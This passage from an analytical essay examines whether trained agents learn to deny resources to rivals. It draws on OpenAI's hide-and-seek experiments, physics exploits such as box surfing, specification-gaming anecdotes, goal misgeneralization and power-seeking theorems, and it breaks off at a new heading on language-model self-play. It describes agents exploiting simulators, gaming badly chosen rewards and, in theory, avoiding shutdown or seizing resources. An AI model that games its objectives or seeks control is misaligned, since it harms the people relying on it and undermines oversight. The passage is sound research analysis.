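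Thorstad objects that even if certain things would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue them. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This objection has little force in the case of the hiders, whose reward included nothing that locking a ramp could damage, but it has more force against predictions about agents trained on many considerations at once.

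Thorstad also examines a conjecture in Turner and colleagues' paper that far-sighted agents with optimal policies will usually gather resources at the expense of everyone else around them. He points out that the paper's theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues give no extended argument that these lead to taking resources from others. Disempowering others might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The ladder with the fruit is a simple case, since Red lost its share by locking the ladder.

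An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. As Thorstad (2024) describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, one decision-maker moves resources between the regions of a universe. It is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if the resources are worth more elsewhere. Anyone living in the drained region would suffer, but the decision-maker gains nothing from their loss, so denial is only a side effect of acquisition.

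Turner and colleagues show that options are useful under most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Thorstad's deeper objection is that this count depends on how the states are divided up. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "shut down" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely among them but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions would then favour entering this network. If that conclusion is right, the danger is easy to avoid. If it's wrong because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, then the number of states is also a poor guide to behaviour in the original case.

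Designers also don't pick reward functions at random, so what holds for most reward functions may not hold for the ones people use. This matters little for the contests in this field, because we know the reward. We can work out from the rules of hide-and-seek that locking a ramp increases the hiders' reward, without averaging over other goals. The POWER results would matter most for agents whose goals we don't know, but their assumptions are also hardest to check for those agents.

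Turner later added a warning to his website's copy of Stavrianos's article. The article treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals, which he now regards as a misconception. In his view, reward is a signal that shapes the network during training, and the trained agent need not be pursuing it. The theorems about POWER describe optimal policies, which training may not find. For example, the hide-and-seek agents trained with small batches had the same rules and rewards as the others, and therefore the same optimal policies, but they never progressed to locking ramps.

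## Physics exploits and how they differ from strategy

The POWER theorems and the game with the ladder both start from a known list of moves, whereas the hide-and-seek agents had to learn by trial and error what the simulator allowed. They found some moves that its designers had not thought of. The best known is box surfing, which got seekers back into the forts after the hiders had locked the ramps.

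### How box surfing works

Baker and colleagues trace one game in which a lone hider locks both ramps and shuts itself in a fort made from two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker gets in as follows:

1. It grabs a loose box and drags it next to one of the locked ramps.
2. It climbs the ramp and steps onto the box, which according to Quanta Magazine is too high to climb without a ramp.
3. It grabs the box it is standing on.
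4. It pushes itself towards the fort, and the box moves with it.
5. It jumps off the box into the fort.

The fourth step is the strange one. An agent in this simulator is a sphere with no legs, and it moves by applying a horizontal force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. Grabbing binds the agent to the box, so the force moves both. If F is the movement force, f is the friction between the box and the floor, and m_agent and m_box are the masses, the pair accelerates at

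a = (F − f) / (m_agent + m_box)

as long as F is larger than f.

A person standing on a box can't do this. Pushing themselves forward also pushes the box backward equally hard, and since they are holding on to the box, the two forces cancel. With nothing outside the pair to push against, F is zero. A person might move the box a little by jerking it, but could not ride it across a room.

The Sociable quotes an announcement in which OpenAI described the agents as "using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics". For surfing, this is slightly misleading. The physics engine seems to have calculated the effect of the force correctly, but the designers had defined the movement action unrealistically, so that it needed no foothold.

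### Why surfing came after ramp locking

While the ramps were loose, seekers had little reason to learn to surf, because they could push a ramp to the fort and climb in without using a box. In the invented numbers from the ramp-locking example, the seekers' average return is −40 with a loose ramp and −123.2 with a locked one. Suppose surfing gets them into the fort as often as a loose ramp does. Learning it would then raise their average return by 83.2 if the ramps are locked, but not at all if they are loose.

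Whether the seekers could ride a box also depended on how the hiders denied them the ramps. Seekers could still use a ramp locked at the edge of the arena to get onto a box. In the quadrant arena, the hiders shut the only ramp in their room and used both boxes as doors, which left the seekers with no ramp to climb and no box to ride. Baker and colleagues report no stage after ramp defence in that arena.

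But locking the ramps was not enough to produce surfing. When the researchers removed the walls from the main arena but kept the other variation, including teams of one to three, the agents went through only four stages. A more direct test of the explanation would be to prevent hiders from moving or locking ramps in the main arena and see whether surfing still appears.

Surfing also made denial much harder for the hiders. The main arena has two ramps and between three and nine boxes. A lone hider with eleven objects to secure has fewer than nine of the 96 preparation steps for each, and those steps must also cover reaching the objects and building a fort. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time, which Baker and colleagues suggest is why the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock the boxes.

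### Other exploits in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's post about the experiment ends with a set of clips headed "Surprising behaviors". Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes four behaviours, including box surfing. The other three are:

- **Endless running:** in rare cases, a hider took a box and kept running with it, out of the play area.
- **Ramp removal:** hiders took advantage of the way the simulator handles contact between objects to get ramps out of the play area.
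- **Launching:** seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and flew upwards.

The description of launching closely matches an OpenAI tweet that Tech Monitor (2019) reproduces, so the list probably follows OpenAI's captions. Benson adds in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that agents removed the ramps by pushing them through the outside walls at certain angles.

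Ramp removal is the only one of the four exploits that denies an opponent anything, and it is more thorough than a lock. If the hiders remove both ramps, the seekers can't get onto a box, so they can't surf either.

The designers dealt with endless running by giving an agent a reward of −10 if it goes outside an 18-metre square. If this applies at every step, as seems likely, a hider that spent all 144 scored steps outside would lose 1,440 points and could gain at most 144 by staying hidden. Packt Hub says the running happened when there was no such penalty.

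The penalty depends only on where the agents are, so it has no effect on surfing or launching, which happen inside the arena. A hider can still use a box as a moving shield while staying within the square. It can also push a ramp out through the wall without penalty if it doesn't follow the ramp. The quadrant arena's penalty for taking objects out covers this last case.

### Three tests for an exploit

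To separate exploits from ordinary tactics, it helps to ask whether the designers intended the behaviour, whether it breaks a rule the simulator enforces, and whether it would work in the world the simulator represents.

| Behaviour | Did the designers intend it? | Does it break an enforced rule? | Would it work in a real arena? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking ramps | They didn't reward it, but they supplied the lock and weren't surprised | No | Yes, with a bolt or clamp |
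| Trapping frozen seekers | No | No | Yes, if the seekers really couldn't move |
| Running away behind a box | No | No, though it now costs points | Yes |
| Box surfing | No | No | No |
| Pushing a ramp through a wall | No | Arguably | No |

The question about enforced rules distinguishes very few of these cases, because an agent in a simulator can generally do only what the simulator permits. The ramp in the wall is a borderline case, because the simulator normally stops objects from passing through walls, but evidently not at every angle. The question matters more for agents that can access the software around a game, such as language models that have tampered with a game instead of playing it.

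Whether trapping counts as an exploit depends on whether the term is defined by the designers' intentions or by physical realism. Baker and colleagues did not foresee trapping, so it is an exploit if the term means any winning behaviour that the simulator allows and its designers did not intend. But pushing an immobile opponent into a corner and blocking the way out is physically possible. The freeze is artificial, since seekers in a playground game would push back, but the designers added it on purpose.

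The two behaviours would also need different fixes. To get rid of surfing, the designers could make the movement force work only on the ground, which would leave the rest of the game as they intended it. Trapping would work just as well under more accurate physics, so to prevent it they would have to change the game itself, perhaps by letting the seekers move from the start.

It therefore seems better to call trapping an unforeseen strategy and surfing a physics exploit. Ramp locking and trapping would both still work in a more accurate simulator, so they are better evidence than surfing of what competition encourages.

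### Exploits without a rival

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction. It sorts 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs or simulated creatures into four groups. One group covers badly chosen scores, where a high score doesn't require what the designer wanted. Trapping fits here, since the reward didn't require the fort the designers wanted. Another group covers software or hardware errors that evolution exposed, and surfing is closer to this one.

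Several of the anecdotes involve creatures that got free energy from a simulator. When Sims evolved swimmers, his program calculated their motion with a simple method whose errors built up during fast movements. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors propelled them through the water at high speed. In a later experiment with soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Tiny robots evolved that sank into the floor between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and they moved along by vibrating.

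These creatures had no opponent to hinder, and selection for speed or distance was enough to produce the exploits. Competition isn't necessary for finding exploits, though it may help by making agents' old methods fail, as it did with surfing.

One anecdote that does involve rivals comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded the boards they stored in memory to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

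This incapacitates the opponent with a move that the designers didn't intend but that is legal on an unlimited board. Against a person playing with pencil and paper, the same move would only waste a turn.

The collection can't be used to estimate how common exploits are, because the organisers chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits". Many teams ended an exploit by patching the simulator, but one group of physicists fixed one exploit and then met another. They were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the evolved solution put every atom at the same point. After they corrected their model, the next solution violated a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

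### Beating the opponent's policy

The tic-tac-toe programs crashed because of a flaw in their own code, not in the game. *Adversarial Policies* found a less obvious flaw in trained agents. The opponent that won You Shall Not Pass without standing up did so by exploiting this flaw in the runner, not simply by lying in its way.

To test this, the researchers hid the opponent from the runner. Instead of the opponent's real position, the runner received a fixed one, typical of the start of a game. Both opponents kept the same policies as before:

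| Opponent | Wins when the runner can see it | Wins when the runner can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial opponent | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see the normal blocker, as one would expect if it needs to see an obstacle to get around it, but became almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the adversarial opponent. The adversarial opponent had been winning by affecting what the runner saw rather than by obstructing it.

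Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so odd behavior alone was not enough to win. The adversarial opponent needed 20 million time steps of training to find postures that worked, while the agents it was trained to beat had each trained for at least 680 million.

These postures all obey the simulated physics, so a more accurate simulator wouldn't help the runner. An opponent could lie down the same way in a real arena, but a competent runner would go past it.

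Retraining the runner against this opponent reduced the opponent's wins from 87% to about 10%. However, when the researchers trained a new opponent against the retrained runner, the new opponent won at least as often as the first had, using a different method: it lay on the ground and tripped the runner.

In this case, removing an exploit led to physical interference, while in hide-and-seek an exploit emerged after the ordinary route into the fort was removed. Training seems to produce whatever behavior works against the current opponent and is easy enough to learn, whether or not it is an exploit.

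### Exploits as evidence about denial

Box surfing gave the hiders their reason to lock the spare boxes, though it isn't itself a form of resource denial. If agents could have moved themselves only while on the ground, the hiders would presumably have kept leaving many of those boxes loose. The earlier ramp locking doesn't depend on this exploit, so it is the safer result to cite.

The ramps that went through the walls in hide-and-seek show that agents can also deny resources to rivals by means that nobody supplied. On the weaker reading of these experiments, denial depends on what the rules make easy. Even then, leaving out locks and tagging beams may not prevent it, because the relevant rules are those of the software as it runs, and the designers of hide-and-seek did not know all of them.

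Physics exploits give less support to the strong reading, that agents trained on outcomes tend to take control of whatever their rivals need. They show that such training can find methods well outside what the designers had in mind, but most of these methods, such as the swimmers' twitching and the seekers' surfing, took nothing from other agents. An agent that is good at finding loopholes will use them to deny resources to rivals only when doing so improves its own result.

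## What "without being told" does and does not prove

Nobody told the hide-and-seek agents to lock ramps, and some writers on AI risk see this as early evidence that trained agents tend to take control of whatever helps them. Hendrycks and colleagues put this view most strongly in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They write that reinforcement-learning agents have already developed instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued as a means to something else, and give tool use in hide-and-seek as their example. Power and resources are often useful means too, so they think more intelligent agents might pursue them. Unless developers push against such behavior, they write, "we should expect that it will sometimes emerge".

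The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Both teams had an incentive to control the boxes and ramps because what they did with them could greatly affect their reward. Carlsmith thinks a sophisticated AI system would probably have the same incentive to control money, computing power and skilled labour if these would help it pursue its objectives.

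The argument from the experiment to a general tendency has five steps:

1. The reward did not mention boxes or ramps.
2. The agents came to control them anyway.
3. They did so because control changed who won.
4. So training on outcomes finds control of resources where it pays.
5. So agents trained on outcomes elsewhere will seek control too.

The conclusion is stronger than either source's claim, since Hendrycks and colleagues write "sometimes" and Carlsmith makes his prediction conditional. But it is equivalent to the strong reading of hide-and-seek.

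### What the designers supplied

It is true that the reward mentioned no objects. However, designers can also influence what agents learn through the arena, the available actions and the information that agents receive:

| What the designers supplied | How it helped hiders to lock ramps |
|---|---|
| A lock action for any nearby box or ramp | One action fixes a ramp in place |
| Locks that only the locking team can release | The ramp stays locked for the rest of the game |
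| A preparation phase with a visible countdown | Hiders reach the ramps first and know how long they have |
| Two movable ramps in the arena | Seekers have a tool worth denying |
| Observations sorted by type of object | Agents don't have to learn to recognise a ramp |

The agents' observations list every visible ramp as a separate item, with its position and velocity, and their network processes these items with weights it uses only for ramps. An agent that saw the arena through a camera would first have to learn to pick ramps out of the image.

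None of this tells an agent to lock a ramp, but all of it together makes locking easy to discover by accident and valuable once discovered. The designers also had reason to prefer arenas of this kind. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that they weren't trying to discourage agents from seeking resources. He writes that they seem instead to have been testing whether tool use would emerge, though he hasn't investigated the set-up's history. The contributions note in Baker and colleagues' paper credits different people with the initial environment, its variants and the final version. An arena that never produced tool use would have been unlikely to become the final version.

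This selection limits what we can learn from the experiment about how common denial is. If researchers adjust a game until agents use tools, the result shows that such games exist, but not what share of all games they make up.

### Whether control changed who won

The second step is hardly in doubt, because the numbers of locked ramps and boxes rose during training. The reason for the increase is harder to establish, because training can preserve harmless by-products as well as useful behaviour, and locking an object takes a hider only time.

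The best evidence that ramp locking affected the result is its timing, since it increased after the seekers had learned to use ramps. The comparison with the curiosity-driven agents, whose reward came from reaching rarely visited states, adds evidence of another kind. In the main version, an agent that had reached state S a total of N(S) times received

0.1 / √N(S)

which is 0.1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth. To make visits countable, Baker and colleagues divided each number describing the state into 30 ranges. They also started the agents and objects in one quarter of the arena, so that there was plenty of new space to explore.

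When the state contained only the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent learned to navigate and moved boxes consistently. Movement decreased substantially, especially for the boxes, when the state also included their rotation and velocity, or when one to three agents received a reward for everything they could observe. Random network distillation rewards agents for states that a second network predicts badly. Although it was designed for complex observations, it did only slightly better than counting in the most complex case.

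A likely reason is that a more detailed state offers easier ways to find something new. One box's position can take 30 × 30 = 900 values. If rotation and velocity add three more numbers, there are 30⁵, or about 24 million, combinations. An agent can then collect rewards by turning or nudging a box instead of taking it anywhere.

The agents that OpenAI described as moving boxes in a seemingly undirected way had no lasting reason to prefer one arrangement of boxes to another. Agents playing hide-and-seek did have a reason, because the arrangement affected who could see whom.

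The comparison is less informative about ramps, because Baker and colleagues measured how far agents and boxes moved, not what the agents locked, and many of the curiosity-driven agents trained in arenas without ramps. A more direct experiment would keep the game and its reward but raise the walls so that seekers couldn't use ramps to get over them. If hiders trained in that arena still dragged the ramps away and locked them, the effect on the outcome of the game could not explain the behavior.

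### How reliably training finds it

If ramp locking did develop because it increased reward, then training on outcomes can teach agents to control a resource. The fourth step is the broader claim that such training does this wherever control increases reward.

Baker and colleagues report that the default model needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the figure they give when describing the stages. At a minute per game, a person would need about 250 years of continuous play to match that. They think training took so long because the reward isn't directly aligned with the behaviour that results. Hiders are rewarded for staying hidden, and locking a ramp serves that goal only indirectly, which makes the result impressive but also makes the behaviour slow to learn.

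However, this needed only 34 hours of computing time and a network with 1.6 million parameters. The number of episodes is also weak evidence about agents that start with some knowledge of tools, like the pretrained ones in *AgentGarten*.

The failures are a bigger problem for the general claim. Besides the runs with small batches and less varied arenas, they include an experiment in which Baker and colleagues limited the value function to what each agent could observe. With the same amount of compute, the seekers learned to use ramps but the hiders never responded, even though locking the ramps would presumably have earned them more reward.

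The result is also fairly robust. In the main experiment, agents on every team shared the same network weights. When the researchers gave each agent its own weights, all six stages still appeared, although training needed more experience. Together with the other games in which denial emerged, this supports a narrower claim than the fourth step: agents trained on outcomes can learn to control resources where doing so improves their results, if the algorithm is good enough and they have enough experience.

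Jaśkowski, who also told Quanta Magazine that he was sceptical about the experiment's usefulness, was questioning its novelty more than the claim that competitive training often finds what works. If such training had already produced inventive strategies in earlier games, that claim is more likely to be true, but hide-and-seek added less to the evidence than its publicity suggested.

### Three readings of a locked ramp

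Knowing why training kept a behaviour doesn't tell us what the agent learned. A hider that locks ramps could have learned at least three different things.

The hider may have learned a habit of dragging away and locking any ramp it sees during the preparation phase, without considering what the seekers could do with the ramp.

The hider may have learned a plan to stop seekers from using ramps, in which its network in some way predicts that they will climb into the fort unless the hider stops them. If so, the hider would lock a ramp only if the seekers could use it.

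Or the agent may have learned a general drive for control, in which case it would lock or take whatever it could, not just ramps.

A habit of locking ramps, a plan to deny rivals useful objects, and a general drive for control would all produce the same behaviour in the training arenas, where competent seekers can use any loose ramp they can reach. Their effects would differ elsewhere. The habit would have little effect in a world without ramps. A planning agent would deny things to its rivals if they had a use for them, while an agent with a general drive would take control even if nobody was competing with it.

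Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the standard method, revaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, say by letting the rat eat its fill, and observes whether it keeps pressing when no food arrives. The rat should stop if its behaviour is goal-directed and continue if it is acting from habit. In such experiments, animals have acted from habit after extensive training but shown goal-directed behaviour in complex tasks. Hide-and-seek involved both, so the animal results don't favour either reading.

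The shared weights slightly support the planning interpretation, because the same network locks ramps as a hider and climbs them as a seeker, so it may contain information about what ramps are for. But agents with separate weights also reached all six stages, so hiders can learn to lock ramps without ever climbing one as a seeker.

### Useful things after they stop being useful

Researchers have used games without rivals to run tests close to the one we need. The closest is Monster Gridworld, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). An agent gets +1 for each apple it collects and −1 if a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy a monster on contact. Like a locked ramp, a shield is valuable only because of what an opponent might do.

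One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 or 200 steps had experienced a world without monsters, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game called Keys and Chests, in which an agent gets a reward for opening chests and each chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were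 now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

The agent's behaviour in training could not have revealed this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that in a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that wants only chests behaves almost the same as one that also wants keys for their own sake, because both end up opening chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that also wants keys makes long detours to collect them. The hide-and-seek arenas resemble the level with few keys, because they contain no useless ramps that would help separate the three readings.

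These experiments make it quite plausible that hiders would lock a useless ramp. They also suggest the tendency may be easy to correct. In another game that Langosco and colleagues used, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem. Including useless ramps in a small share of training arenas might similarly teach hiders to leave them alone.

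### A test with a useless ramp

To apply the idea to hide-and-seek, researchers could stop training hiders after they have learned ramp defence but before they have met box surfing. They could then place the hiders and a ramp on one side of a wall, with the seekers on the other. In one arena the wall would have a doorway wide enough for the ramp, and in the other the wall would be solid, so the ramp could never help the seekers.

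The comparison needs many games because trained agents choose partly at random. As Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, a trained machine can be copied exactly, unlike a person or a rat. Identical hiders can therefore play in both arenas, and any consistent difference must come from the wall.

A solid wall cannot separate a habit from a general drive, since both predict that the hider will lock the ramp. This requires a different object, such as a box low enough for seekers to climb without a ramp:

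| Object | Habit tied to ramps | Plan against climbing | General drive for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp behind a solid wall | Locks it | Leaves it | Locks it |
| Low box that seekers could climb | Leaves it | Locks it | Locks it |
| Box that seekers have no use for | Leaves it | Leaves it | Locks it |

The hiders' treatment of spare boxes in the original experiment roughly matches the bottom row. Between learning ramp defence and learning to defend against surfing, hiders left many boxes loose for more than 300 million episodes. They later locked more of them in the same preparation time, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. This is evidence against a general drive to control everything within reach, but not against a weaker drive that more urgent tasks can override.

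The test could still mislead. Hiders sense walls mainly through range sensors, so a hider that locks the ramp behind a solid wall may not have detected that there is no doorway. Researchers would also need to check that the hiders behave competently in the new arena, since a confused hider might wander past the ramp without having chosen to leave it unlocked.

Even if the hider's value function predicted a higher return when a useless ramp is locked, that would not settle how the hider acts, because the value function and the policy can learn different things. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that the value function gave its highest predictions just before the wall at the end of the level. When they made this wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases instead of stopping in front of it.

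*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used a similar design with a language model. The study removed the door from a maze but left its key, and used an identical maze without the key for comparison. The useless key changed the model's route and made it less successful.

### Five new tasks

Whatever the hiders learned, the fifth step requires a reason to expect control in other settings. One possible reason is transfer, where an agent applies what it learned in hide-and-seek to something new. Baker and colleagues tested this by replacing the final layer of the trained network and training the agents further on five tasks. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained with a curiosity reward.

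| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box in a set of rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to change rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put boxes on up to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
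| Object Counting | Remember how many of six boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slightly slower |

In Object Counting, the researchers left the agent's policy unchanged and trained only a small extra network to read the answer from its memory.

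Shelter Construction is the most striking failure because hiders build shelters all the time. The task casts 100 rays from the outer walls towards a cylinder, and each ray that hits it reduces the agent's reward by 0.001 per step. The penalty for an exposed cylinder can reach 15 points over the 150 steps, and a complete shelter reduces it to zero. Hiders had learned to push boxes together and close gaps around themselves just before seekers started looking, but this experience gave them no advantage in sheltering a cylinder.

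Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were "entangled and difficult to fine-tune", meaning roughly that the network has no separate skill of putting a box in a chosen place that a new task could reuse. They suggest that the gains on three tasks came from reusing learned representations of the scene, while the other two tasks would have required reusing skills.

The researchers also repeated the tests with agents from each of the six stages, and the results fit this explanation. On Lock and Return, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first, so memory and navigation seem to have improved. On the two building tasks, agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as agents that had built forts and locked ramps.

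We still can't tell from these tests whether the hiders had a general drive for control. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish ability (what a machine can do when the situation calls for it) from disposition (what it does when its abilities are intact). The five tasks measure ability. Two of them directly reward the agent for locking boxes, and none includes a rival, so they can't show whether an agent would deny a rival something without being rewarded for it. However, because their skills transferred poorly, these particular agents are less likely to be good at taking control elsewhere, even if they were disposed to.

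### More ramps and more boxes

Baker and colleagues also tested zero-shot generalisation by putting the agents in modified versions of hide-and-seek without any further training. The hiders' reward fell only gradually with three or four ramps instead of two, or with four to six hiders instead of at most three, and it fell even more slowly with extra boxes.

The agents had therefore not memorised one exact set-up. But the hiders' success with extra ramps doesn't show that they understood what ramps are for. A hider that habitually locked every ramp it saw could deal with a third one just as well as a hider with a plan.

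The hiders' reward is also an imperfect measure because the seekers faced the unfamiliar arenas too. It would be more informative to count how many of the extra ramps the hiders locked and how often the seekers used the rest.

The agents' skills carried over when the same game had more of the same objects, but helped little when the task changed. The computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to train agents for a particular niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of humans and higher animals to solve problems they have never met. So far, the hide-and-seek agents look more like agents trained for a niche.

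Members of the team were also cautious. Baker told the magazine that the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient", and Mordatch said it wasn't clear that they organise knowledge as people do. Their paper calls the results a proof of concept and says the arena as it stands probably won't produce more than six strategies.

### Agents that rediscover control

The poor transfer results do not refute Carlsmith, because his argument doesn't rely on hide-and-seek agents carrying their habits into the world. He expects other, more sophisticated agents to work out that control is useful. Such an agent would understand its situation well enough to plan, and would see that money or computing power helps with its objective, much as Red can see that locking the ladder keeps Blue off the roof.

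This is a more plausible route to the fifth step, but hide-and-seek supports it only indirectly. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much planning the agents do. If hiders lock ramps out of habit, this shows that training over millions of games can favor taking control, but not that an agent can see the value of control in advance, which his prediction requires.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue theoretically that incentives to seek power can carry over to new situations. They assume that a trained agent has learned one of the goals consistent with its training rewards. Under this and other simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutting down when given that choice in a new situation. The proof does not cover taking resources from rivals, or agents that have learned only a habit rather than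 a goal.

Developers of other systems may also discourage agents from taking control, which nobody did in hide-and-seek. Carlsmith thinks training will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that developers can observe.

A simple extension of the experiment would be to penalize hiders for locking ramps. In the invented example where locking a ramp raised a hider's average return by 83.2, locking would still be well worthwhile with a penalty of 10, but not with a penalty of 100. Training hiders with a range of penalties would show how large a penalty it takes to stop them from locking ramps. It would also show whether they then leave the ramps to the seekers or drag them into the fort, which would not be penalized.

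## What outcome training has taught language models about resources

Training language models differs from hide-and-seek in several ways that affect whether outcome training can teach a language-model agent what it taught the hiders. For example, developers train language models to follow rules as well as to succeed at tasks.

### Four conditions for the lesson to carry over

Outcome training can teach resource denial only if it includes a rival and a resource that both sides need. The agent has to try denial occasionally, because training can only reinforce actions that occur. The algorithm has to be able to link the denial to the better result, and the rest of the agent's training must not suppress the behaviour.

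| Condition | Hide-and-seek agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contested resource | Ramps and boxes that both teams could use | Absent from many training tasks, such as solving a maths problem |
| Exploration | Random moves and a one-step lock action | Knowledge of sabotage and hoarding from human text, and the ability to write code |
| Credit | A value function that compares positions within a game | Often a single reward for a whole answer or task |
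| Suppression | None for locking | Further training on rules and character |

The missing rival is the most obvious gap, because practising maths problems gives a model no reason to learn denial.

Exploration, however, is much easier for a language model. Its training text already contains examples of sabotage, and a command that deletes another program's file is only a few words long.

This head start makes the evidence harder to interpret. The hiders can only have learned ramp locking in training, but a language model may sabotage a rival because outcome training reinforced it, because the prompt suggested it, or because the model is imitating text it was originally trained on. To isolate the effect of outcome training, researchers have to compare the same model before and after that training, using the same prompt.

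### Self-play on three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play. One network played both sides of each game, and the prompt specified which player it was. The model received a reward only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

| Game | What the players compete for | What denial could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Squares on a 3 × 3 grid | Taking the square that would complete the opponent's line |
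| Kuhn Poker | Chips, using a deck of three cards | Very little, since players can only check, bet, call or fold |
| Simple Negotiation | Wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which the players value differently | Refusing a trade that would help the other player more |

In tic-tac-toe, a player that blocks a line also gains a square, so the move is both acquisition and denial. Liu and colleagues list blocking among the skills the game requires. A model trained on all three games won 54.3% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the untrained model won 17.5%. Such a large improvement probably required more frequent blocking, but this is a weak form of denial that any competent player has to learn.

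In the negotiation game, a model rewarded for winning could learn to refuse trades that benefit both players. Suppose the winner is the player whose holdings gain more value, and Blue offers Red a trade that would add 2 to Red's holdings and 5 to Blue's. Red would gain 3 less than Blue, so a reward for winning would teach it to refuse, while a reward for the value of its own holdings would teach it to accept.

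We can't tell whether the models learned to deny resources, because Liu and colleagues don't report how often they refused trades or blocked lines. They measured win rates, scores on reasoning tests, and patterns in the models' written reasoning. To find the patterns, they asked GPT-4.1 to identify whatever recurred in the text, without giving it a list to look for. This could in principle have turned up plans to obstruct the opponent, but all 290 games analyzed were Kuhn Poker, which offers the fewest opportunities for denial.

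Snake, one of the games used only for testing, would be a better place to look. Players steer snakes around a grid to collect apples while avoiding the walls, themselves and each other. The trained model won 31.6% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 7.8% for the untrained model. It may have become better at finding apples, avoiding collisions or cutting off its opponent, and the win rates are compatible with any of these.

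### Whether self-play could find and credit denial

Training consisted of 400 steps with 128 samples each, or 51,200 samples. The hide-and-seek agents needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence. If each sample is one game, a move that the untrained model makes once in a thousand games would turn up about 51 times. A move it makes once in a million games would have a 5% chance of turning up, whereas the hide-and-seek agents would have made it about 132 times. A short training run can therefore strengthen tactics that the model already tries occasionally, but the model is unlikely to discover very rare ones that way.

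Once a tactic turns up, the algorithm has to credit it. Liu and colleagues gave every turn that a player took in a game the same credit,

A = R − b

where R is the player's result and b is the running average result for its role in that game. The separate averages matter because moving first can be an advantage. Near the end of training, the first player won about 62% of self-play games and the second player 38%. If these figures applied to a single game without draws, b would be 0.24 for the first player, so each of its turns would get 0.76 after a win and −1.24 after a loss.

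Now suppose that a rarely used blocking move raises the first player's chance of winning to 72%. Its average credit is

0.72 × 0.76 − 0.28 × 1.24 = 0.20

The result of a single game varies much more than this effect, so it takes about 20 games for the random error to shrink to the effect's size. That is easy when games last about ten moves. In a software task with hundreds of commands, a helpful command shares credit with many useless ones, and the method can take much longer to tell them apart.

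Self-play also improved the models' performance outside games. It raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. The hide-and-seek agents, however, transferred little of what they had learned to new tasks. If a language model did learn to deny resources to opponents in self-play, it might well carry that habit into more new tasks than the hide-and-seek agents could.

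But competition doesn't account for all of this gain. Liu and colleagues also trained the model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. Without having to beat an opponent, the imitating model achieved slightly more than half of the improvement, reaching a score of 39.7%.

Most of the models in the study were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions or rules, so the results provide little evidence about suppression. Liu and colleagues did not observe significant reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend, but they consider it a risk in more complex games.

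### Programs that fight over memory

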